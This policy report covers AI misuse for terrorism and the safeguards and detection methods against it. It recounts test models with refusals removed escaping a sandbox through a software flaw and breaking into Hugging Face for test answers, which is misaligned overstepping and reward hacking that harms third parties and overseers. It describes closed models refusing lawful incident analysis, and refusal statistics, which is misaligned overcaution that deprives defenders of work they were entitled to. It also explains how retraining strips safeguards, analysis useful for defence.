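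Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning attacks. An extraordinarily accurate test might catch 99% of the attackers and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so a flagged user would have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker.

If p is the share of users who are attackers, s is the share of attackers that a test catches, and f is the share of innocent users that it flags, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is one in a million, the test is useful only if f is tiny.

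Now suppose that a company has only 10,000 customers, including 10 attackers, and uses a much worse test, which catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers. It flags nine attackers and about 100 innocent people, so a flagged customer has about a one in 12 chance of being an attacker. Although this test makes ten times as many mistakes per person, a customer it flags is about 80 times as likely to be an attacker, because attackers are a thousand times more common in the smaller group.

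To match that one in 12 by testing all 100 million users once, the service would have to cut its false positives to about 1,100, or one for every 91,000 innocent users.

Narrowing the group helps only if attackers make up a larger share of the smaller group. If the company had picked 10,000 of the 100 million users at random, it would expect to find 0.01 attackers among them. It needs to select users by something attackers do much more often than other people, such as buying bomb ingredients. Downloading a stripped model is probably a weak sign, because so many hobbyists do it.

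Narrowing the group also leaves out some attackers. If the smaller group contains only 10 of the original 100 attackers, the company catches nine of the 100 instead of 99. Those it misses might use another provider, run a small model at home or plan an attack without AI.

The service could keep the larger group by using a second test. If it applies the less accurate test to everyone the first one flagged, it catches 89 attackers and wrongly flags about 1,000 people.

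| Approach | Attackers caught, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 million users once | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Test a group of 10,000 that includes 10 attackers | 9 | About 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| Test all 100 million, then retest those flagged | 89 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

Retesting looks like the best of the three, but the calculation assumes the tests' errors are unrelated. Both tests might wrongly flag a novelist writing about a bombing for the same reason. The service also has to examine everyone's conversations, which many users would resent, and it can't do so when people run models on their own computers.

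The harm from a false positive depends on what the company does next. If reviewers spent ten minutes reading each of 100,000 flagged conversations, the work would take about nine person-years, but most users would never notice. Closing 100,000 accounts would be far worse, and the police could not investigate 100,000 reports.

Companies still face pressure to report more people. The family of a child critically wounded in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company knew about the attacker's long-range planning, according to ASIS International. If a court agrees, other companies may start to report people on weaker evidence.

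### What refusals cost Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a well-documented example of what safeguards can cost a lawful user.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, where they could install software only through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its systems to get them.

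The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the models used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, collected login credentials there and spread to several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but enough succeeded for them to get in and spread.

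Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then gave a log of the attack to leading closed models to work out what the attackers had done. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face reported that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on their own computers also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company.

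Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, helped write a post-mortem of the breach. Lee says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not distinguish between real malware and code left over from the test. The refusals slowed the investigators when time was short, but did not cause that damage.

OpenAI realised that its own models had attacked Hugging Face only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of its models breaking out of test environments. Meanwhile, another developer's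 safeguards obstructed Hugging Face.

People drew different lessons from the refusals. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, added that a provider might flag a defender's account in the middle of an emergency. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, stating that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

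Sacks is right about requests to read an attack log, because the refusals protected nobody and a capable alternative was available. The argument is weaker for requests whose answers would directly help an attacker. Many known plotters used whichever chatbot was easiest to find, so a refusal might still stop some people even if another model would have agreed.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* offers a better explanation. The models could do the work, but their provider could not check that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems or that the request came from its security team. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for controlling how organisations share data, proposes attaching proof of both to a request so that a provider could make a narrow exception. OpenMined is still testing the technology.

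After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. Such arrangements help most when an organisation joins before an attack. Lee advises security teams to choose and test a capable open-weight model in advance rather than rely on exceptions.

The competition data give some idea of how often safeguards obstruct lawful work. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 12.2% of the students' requests overall, but 34.3% of those for analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those for "system hardening" (making a computer harder to attack). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures may be too high because the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, and current models may behave differently.

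The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But the researchers could predict refusals much better from a request's overall meaning than from those terms. So defenders can't reliably avoid refusals by choosing different words, because the work itself resembles an attack.

Hugging Face had the computers and the expertise to run GLM-5.2 itself, but a small company under attack might have neither. If the United States had banned Chinese open models, as some officials wanted, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used the one that worked.

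Safeguards against terrorism could obstruct bomb-disposal teams, police who analyse seized plans and moderators who review extremist manuals. Most of these people work for known institutions, so providers could verify them in advance more easily than they could verify millions of programmers.

### How to judge whether a measure is well scoped

A well-scoped measure stops a large share of harmful use with little effect on other users. Calculating that share requires counting all attackers, including those the measure cannot reach. If only 10% of attackers use a provider's model, a provider that catches 90% of them has caught 9% of the total. Attackers who switch to another model after a refusal should not count as stopped.

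The burden on lawful users depends on how many people a measure affects and how badly. An unnecessary refusal is a nuisance for most people but can be serious for a company dealing with a break-in. Losing an account is worse, and a visit from the police is worse still. Developers could measure part of this burden by testing their safeguards on real requests from lawful users, as Campbell and colleagues did. If a developer publishes only how often its model refuses dangerous requests, it can improve its score by making the model refuse everything.

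People whom a measure wrongly blocks also need a way to appeal that is fast enough to help them. Hugging Face could not have waited a week for an answer. But an attacker can also claim to be a researcher, so the decision has to rest on evidence beyond the user's claim. When a government has labelled someone a terrorist, the appeal should go to a court or another independent body, because the agency that applied the label may have had political reasons.

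Finally, some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A provider can adjust a classifier within days, and a repository can restore a model that it should not have deleted. The suspension of Fable 5 took 18 days to end, and customers could not recover the lost time. A law can include an expiry date, so that legislators must consider the evidence before renewing it. A short delay before publishing a model's weights is also easy to reverse, because the developer can end it at any time but can never take back the weights once they are published.

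## Measures before a model is released

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to make the safeguards harder to remove, test what an attacker could turn the model into, and decide who may download it. Changes to the model at this stage carry over into every copy, including those on private laptops, unless somebody undoes them. They also affect lawful users, because the developer can't yet tell who will download the model.

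### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes a large collection of text. A developer can filter that collection so that the model never learns about certain subjects. Refusal training only teaches the model not to share what it has learned, so the model will readily share it once that training is removed.

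In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering is harder to undo. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

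The researchers then asked the models about harmless biology related to weapons. On the harder of two sets of questions, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the easier set, they did better than guessing but worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense outside biology.

Next, the researchers simulated an attack by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted learning it through 10,000 steps (rounds of changes to the weights), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, so a hospital that adapted a filtered model would be unlikely to undo the filter's effect by accident.

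Filtering the training data gives modest protection in absolute terms. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable material could undo the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect that getting the material would be harder than retraining the model. Their material came from a research project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be more difficult to assemble. But only one person has to retrain the model, because anyone can then download that version.

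Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and, for each one, gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. A group with a weapons manual could therefore ask a filtered model to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information by searching, a person can too, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because GAO was concerned about how quickly chatbots combined public information into a plan.

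Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared hiding individual words and phrases from the model with discarding whole documents. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, hiding words and phrases reduced the model's grasp of medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Discarding whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

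Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, studied protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for under $80 of computing even in the largest model. Unlike the weapons-related texts, most of these sequences are already public, so an attacker could easily find them.

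Weak filtering may achieve almost nothing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this halving. Outsiders cannot tell whether other developers do better. UK AISI notes that some companies report filtering but have not published how they do it or how well it works.

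All the models in the filtering experiments are much smaller than the strongest open ones. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering had more effect on larger models and was harder to reverse, which is encouraging, but these trends may not hold for models as large as Kimi K3.

### Why biology is easier to filter than planning

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from its propensities. Knowledge consists of precise facts that a model learns from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents can leave a real gap. Propensities, such as a tendency to produce insults or go along with harmful requests, do not require particular facts. Filtering out offensive text has worked much less well in experiments, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues add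 that the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes whole scientific domains, but not when it removes narrow topics within them.

Like a propensity, the ability to plan an attack doesn't come from a small set of documents that a developer could remove. A model learns to compare routes, divide up tasks and draw up timetables from millions of documents about weddings, deliveries and football matches, and it can apply the same skills to terrorism. Removing enough text to prevent this would leave the model unable to plan anything else.

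Filtering a model's training data would only partly limit its help with explosives. A filter could probably remove many recipes, because they are precise knowledge, but it would also make the model less useful to mining engineers and bomb-disposal teams. Groups that already have a recipe could still give it to the model, and Boko Haram's fighters knew how to build bombs before they had chatbots. Filtering would do more to stop a novice who wants a biological weapon than to stop the bombings and raids that terrorists actually carry out.

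Much of the harm that filtering does to legitimate users falls on biologists. A keyword filter cannot distinguish weapons research from vaccine research, because both mention pathogens. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* cut the share of documents discarded in the last stage of training from 9.4% to 5.0%. Rathi and Radford found that hiding individual words instead of whole documents did less damage to a model's knowledge of related biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. Their filtered models, which were meant to lose medical knowledge, were ten times less likely to answer people's health questions correctly. This shows what users would lose if a developer chose to remove a whole field.

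The protein models give the clearest measure of the loss. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well each model ranked the effects of mutations in proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much accuracy as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter would therefore leave virologists with a much weaker tool, though cancer researchers might never notice it.

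The loss also varied between viruses. In the largest model, it was greatest for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost absent for the family that includes influenza. Each result rests on fewer than ten sets of laboratory data. Still, the difference suggests that a filter can hinder research on one virus while giving almost no protection against misuse of another. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found signs that Evo 2, a genetics model, held information about how virulent influenza strains are, even though its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data.

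A university laboratory could restore what the filter removed as cheaply as an attacker could, so the filter hampers biologists less but offers little protection on its own. Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data. Their models did not readily learn about one viral family from data on others, so withholding new data on a dangerous family might work, but it would not help with sequences that are already public.

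### Safeguards that resist removal

A developer can also leave the training data unfiltered and try to build safeguards that survive retraining. Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. In principle, these methods can cover more than filtering, because a developer could train a model to resist helping with an attack plan even though planning is an ordinary skill.

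Most of these safeguards are easy to undo in practice. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that a small amount of retraining can reverse unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, retraining on harmless text quickly disabled circuit breaking but didn't affect models trained on filtered data.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that training after the fact mostly changes how a model uses its abilities, without removing them. An attacker then only has to bring them back, which is much easier than teaching the model from scratch.

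Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that papers on the subject use different attacks, different assumptions about the attacker and different measures of success. A method can look strong because its inventors tried only weak attacks. *TamperBench* offers a common set of nine kinds of tampering and applies them to 21 open-weight models, so that developers can at least compare defences on the same terms.

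Combining methods helps somewhat. Filtering alone could not stop a model from using dangerous information in a passage the user supplied, but when O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a filtered model, it became much worse at this. Every defence they tested failed when they both retrained the model and supplied the information. They also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit, and in many cases the model did better on the weapons-related questions afterward, perhaps because the false texts still taught it to recognise the subject.

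These methods can also damage lawful skills. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmless and hazardous science share so much vocabulary that a model represents them in similar ways. Erasing hazardous knowledge can therefore weaken harmless knowledge, even if the model's general-knowledge scores don't change. An earlier method made models noticeably less fluent.

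Özcan and colleagues also mention Deep-Lock, a more drastic technique that would encrypt a model's weights so that only people with a key could modify it. If it worked, users would lose the freedom to adapt the model, which is one of the main reasons they want open weights. Özcan and colleagues consider all of these techniques early-stage but worth funding. That seems fair, as long as nobody uses them to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without them.

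### Testing the model an attacker would build

Since people will remove the safeguards, a developer needs to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI's 2025 assessment of gpt-oss-120b is the best-documented attempt to measure this. OpenAI began by defining an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, data on the dangerous subject and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch.

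Wallace and colleagues then did what such an attacker might do. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, which barely reduced its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, letting it look up information with a web browser, and separately in hacking, using puzzles from security competitions.

On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but a retrained version scored higher than human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded that the model was no help.

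The retrained model did less well on other biology tests and remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training in hacking made little difference. The model failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints, mostly because it used its time poorly or abandoned promising approaches.

OpenAI first used these results to judge whether the model had reached its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded it had not. OpenAI then considered whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, already scored about as well as gpt-oss, and OpenAI published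 the weights.

The test is fairly convincing because OpenAI's staff had better training methods than almost any attacker. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools, and they did not try adding back the biology that had been filtered out. An attacker today can also retrain the same gpt-oss weights with data and methods that did not exist in August 2025.

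Worst-case testing could cover any terrorist use that a developer thinks to include. OpenAI covered biology and hacking, so its results don't measure the risk from bombs or attack planning. A test for those would need different comparisons, because it should measure whether the model plans an attack better than a person could with a web search and a map.

By itself, testing only delays lawful users' access to a model, as when OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Developers bear most of the cost, and a university that publishes a small model could not afford to imitate an attacker with a budget of millions. Users lose more if a developer decides to keep the weights private because of the results.

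### Whether one more release matters

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. If terrorists can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one barely hinders them, but it deprives lawful users of a model that might be cheaper, better in their language or easier to run.

The difficulty with OpenAI's standard is that each release changes what is already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls the standard "a moving target" and notes that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Either company could have argued that its model added little because gpt-oss was already available.

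Small permitted increases in dangerous ability can add up to an unacceptable level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts agree that a score above 70 would be unacceptable. If a rule allows developers to publish models that score up to three points higher than the best open model, the seventh release can reach 71 without any developer breaking the rule.

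Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI themselves warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a high level of risk without a clear jump in any single release. They recommend also considering absolute risk. In the example, a fixed limit of 70 would stop the seventh release, however little it added to the risk.

The baseline is also rising quickly. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

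The choice of comparison also matters. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, using a version without refusals to represent what an attacker could get through jailbreaks. But OpenAI can notice misuse of o3 and close the account, so an open model with the same score is more useful to an attacker. Comparisons with other open models avoid this problem, but models with equal scores can still differ in size, and a terrorist would gain much more from one that runs on a laptop than from one that needs a data centre.

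A fixed limit works only if most developers accept it. If the limit is a score of 70 and a holdout publishes a model that scores 75, other developers achieve little by stopping at 70 and will feel pressure to follow. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for avoiding pointless restrictions below the limit, but a poor reason to be the first to cross it.

### Choosing which attacker to plan for

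A limit must also specify whom the model would help. A model that is useless to a novice may save an experienced chemist months of work. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. The Hong trial, with novices in a real laboratory, found no significant difference on its core tasks. A developer could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on the kind of person and task its limit specifies.

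Zhang examined how the published safety policies of 12 developers describe attackers. The policy of the company Magic specifies a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and four describe no attacker for hacking or for weapons of mass destruction. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

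Zhang makes the assumptions explicit by dividing each attribute of an attacker into levels. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. The lowest level of technical skill is writing prompts for an existing chatbot, and the fourth of five is changing a model's weights. The table roughly places two attackers from earlier sections, and the one OpenAI imagined, on some of these levels.

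| Attacker | Technical skill | Organisation | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Finnish teenager | Writes prompts | Alone | Probably under $1,000 | Months |
| A Boko Haram AI unit | Writes prompts, including jailbreaks | Large group that trains successors | Unknown | Years |
| OpenAI's assumed attacker | Changes a model's weights | Not specified | $1 million to $10 million | Not specified |

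The hypothetical attacker in OpenAI's test has far more technical skill than either the teenager or Boko Haram, and almost certainly far more money than the teenager. Assuming such an attacker is sensible for estimating the worst case, but it gives little idea of what a patient teenager could do with the result. Boko Haram's strength is organisation, which tests where a single model answers questions hardly measure.

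Profiles also affect how testers count success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone looking for flaws in software on their own computer can keep trying after that many failures, but the failures would probably expose someone breaking into a live network.

Writing a profile places no burden on lawful users, and it can protect them from excessive caution. If a model is dangerous only in the hands of a government weapons laboratory, withholding it from everyone would do little against terrorism.

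### Tiers and managed access

A developer with test results and a safety threshold can choose an option between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues sketch several levels of openness without fixing the boundaries between them. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights. The paper compares this to UK Biobank, which shares medical data with approved scientists who agree to protect it.

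A stricter option is a sandbox, where researchers work with the model on controlled computers but cannot copy its weights. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The levels differ greatly in how well they would stop terrorists. Once hundreds of researchers have downloaded the weights, a single leak has the same effect as publication. A sandbox lets the developer monitor and withdraw the model, but it excludes people who chose open weights so they could work privately.

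New training methods could let a developer restrict only the dangerous part of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to concentrate knowledge of each dual-use subject in a separate module during training. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and on for approved users. In models of up to five billion weights, this worked almost as well as filtering the data separately for each version. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a similar method, in which one training run produces a safe model for general users and a full one for vetted users.

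This would suit biology well, because the public version could be open-weight while virologists used the full version through a service or a sandbox. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed service could instead give trusted users' models access to a database of the knowledge that a filter removed. They found that a filtered model can still use information it is given, which is a weakness of filtering but would be useful here. Neither arrangement makes the public version harder to retrain.

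Keeping an ability in a restricted version for approved users would not work for planning, because there is no distinct group of planners to approve. Nearly everyone who uses a language model needs help organising something, so a developer could not restrict that ability without restricting the whole model.

Managed access also favours people who can easily prove that they deserve it. A virologist at a large university has an employer who can vouch for them and an ethics committee that has reviewed the work. A student, an independent researcher or a scientist at a little-known institute in a poorer country may have neither, even though open weights have been especially valuable to such people. Approval by a recognised national laboratory or scientific society could help some of them, if it doesn't take months.

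## Measures after a model is released

Once a model's weights are public, three groups can still limit its use: sites that host copies can take them down, companies that rent out computers can refuse customers, and authorities can prosecute people who misuse the model. These measures mostly affect people who haven't yet found a copy with its safeguards removed, or who need someone else's computers to run one.

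### Removing and restricting models on repositories

Before uploading anything, Hugging Face users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could help generate pro-terror or child sexual exploitation material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), which archives the rules as they stood in August. Hugging Face can remove an upload and suspend or close the uploader's account. Users who disagree can complain to the company or take the dispute to a certified outside body.

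The rule followed pressure from Australia. In December 2024 the country's online safety regulator, eSafety (2024), announced that two new industry standards would cover marketplaces offering generative AI models. The standards put pro-terror material in the same top category as child sexual exploitation material. In November 2025 eSafety reported that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. According to Cyber Daily, the new duty applies to all account holders, so a regulator in a fairly small market changed the main repository's written rules for everyone.

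The rule has had less effect on what Hugging Face hosts. Read literally, it would cover almost every model stripped of its safeguards, because the uploader has removed what reduced the risk. Yet *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags showed that their safeguards had been removed. In early October Hugging Face took down one that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. It left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

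A separate Hugging Face rule bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that someone designed it for any of these purposes. If Hugging Face judges a model's design by its description, an uploader can comply by describing the model in more neutral terms.

People who know the technique disagree about whether repositories should host models whose safeguards have been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering such a model to everybody was different. Like a ban, taking these models off repositories would mainly hinder plotters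 who use whatever tool is easiest to find.

Hugging Face also has options short of removal. Its older guidance lists making a model less visible in feeds, asking the uploader to make it private, and gating it, so that users must meet some condition before downloading it. At least one of the stripped models Stokel-Walker found is behind a gate where users only have to accept the uploader's conditions. That will stop hardly anyone, although a gate that requires a verified account would at least record who downloaded the file. Hugging Face's "not for all audiences" label is weaker still, since visitors can click past the warning. Labels are more useful to a company that wants to avoid installing a stripped model by mistake.

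Models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find at present because their uploaders advertise them with tags. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July (AI Forensics, 2026), and about one in 450 had such tags. If the site began deleting all tagged models, uploaders would stop using the tags, and staff would have to test models instead. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically found apps on the site capable of producing sexual images of people without their consent. A similar program could send each new text model a short set of requests that it ought to refuse, starting with copies of the most capable models, where missing safeguards matter most.

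According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model on the platform opens a public discussion. This is sensible for a broken file, but publicly reporting that a model gives accurate bomb recipes would advertise it. A private channel for such reports would avoid this without burdening anyone.

When users expect a site to remove models, they quickly copy them elsewhere. The image-model site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai's users then organised to download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before removal, which was fair to them but also gave other users time to copy the models. Repositories could remove the most dangerous models without notice and share digital fingerprints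 of the files, so that other sites could block exact copies. However, changing a few of the weights would produce a new fingerprint, and the sites would have to test the altered copy again.

Some people who lose access will have good reasons for wanting it, as Tech Against Terrorism did for its pilot. Repositories that remove such models should let vetted testers keep using them.

### Model cards, use policies and licences

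A model usually comes with a model card, a page describing what it does and how its developer tested it. Some developers add a use policy listing forbidden uses, and most attach a licence setting the legal terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined these documents for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

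| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information in the card | 75.2% |
| A use policy | 21.2% |

The cards often contain little safety information. Chae and colleagues found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 cards, but a word search cannot distinguish a careful test from a passing mention. Many cards warn that the model may generate harmful content but do not explain how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. The amount of safety documentation varied by developer and was almost unrelated to a model's popularity. Meta and Google wrote more, while Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, had much less.

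Model cards also tend to omit a model's ancestry. A developer may train one model on another's outputs, or merge several, and a business that downloads the result can't tell where its safety behaviour came from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models behind a new one, describe its safety training and report how it behaved under realistic attack. A hospital could then see that a model descended from one whose safety training had been removed. Repositories could also use the ancestry to find related copies of a dangerous model, provided the uploaders had reported it truthfully.

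Use policies are rare, and they also have a legal problem. Most of the 500 models carry permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use and change the model for almost any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source forbids a licence from excluding any field of use, so a developer that adds a list of prohibited uses contradicts its own licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. US courts are generally sceptical that people accept terms merely because a page links to them.

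Developers can write the restrictions into the licence, as Meta does for Llama. About 18% of the models had a custom licence like this. Even these licences may be difficult to enforce, because open licences rest on copyright, which requires human authorship, and an automated process produces a model's weights. No court has settled whether copyright covers weights, according to Chae and colleagues. A developer that asked a repository to take down a copy with its safeguards removed might therefore fail on copyright grounds, and a developer that had used Apache 2.0 would already have allowed the modification.

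A licence is unlikely to deter a terrorist, but it can influence companies that can be sued, such as an inference provider selling access to a model stripped of its safeguards. Chae and colleagues recommend attaching standard use policies to licences written for open weights, which would at least give developers firmer grounds for acting against such a company. Lawful users would have to check another set of terms, and small developers would have to write more documentation.

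### Customer checks by inference providers

An inference provider that offers a fixed list of models can leave out those stripped of their safeguards. Excluding them is harder when customers upload their own weights or rent bare machines. Adam Hadley suggests that providers check customers who run stripped models at scale, but he doesn't define "at scale" or specify the check.

When a customer uploads model weights, the provider could first run a short test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, without reading any of the customer's prompts. It would ask the customer for more information only if the model failed and the customer wanted to offer it to the public or run it on many chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 50,000 customers, 2,000 of whom upload their own weights, and that 40 of those models fail. Staff could review those 40 customers individually,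 and the other 49,960 would not have to explain themselves.

Existing guidance for cloud and internet companies does not cover terrorist misuse of AI models well. In January 2025 the US government told cloud companies to look for warning signs when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The government was concerned about advanced technology going abroad, and a terrorist renting a small machine would not have triggered the guidance. The UK government's *Voluntary Guidance for Internet Infrastructure Providers on Preventing Terrorism Online* is about terrorism, but it defines terrorism content as material that it is an offence to upload or make available to others. A chatbot's private answer to one customer fits that definition poorly.

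For a flagged customer, the provider would need to record a verified name, the payment details, a fingerprint of the model file, the amount of computing used and the stated purpose. It would not need to keep the prompts. After an attack, police could learn that a suspect had rented a model with its safeguards removed, but not what the suspect had asked it. Keeping the prompts would help the police more, but it would also mean storing patients' records, lawyers' drafts and journalists' notes where hackers or a hostile government might get them. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the basic records after a fixed period and keep prompts only when there is specific evidence of a planned attack.

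Identity checks also exclude people who can't prove who they are, or who have good reason not to. A dissident might want a model stripped of its safeguards because ordinary models refuse to discuss how to avoid surveillance. A provider could let a recognised human rights organisation vouch for the dissident, who would still have to trust that organisation with their identity.

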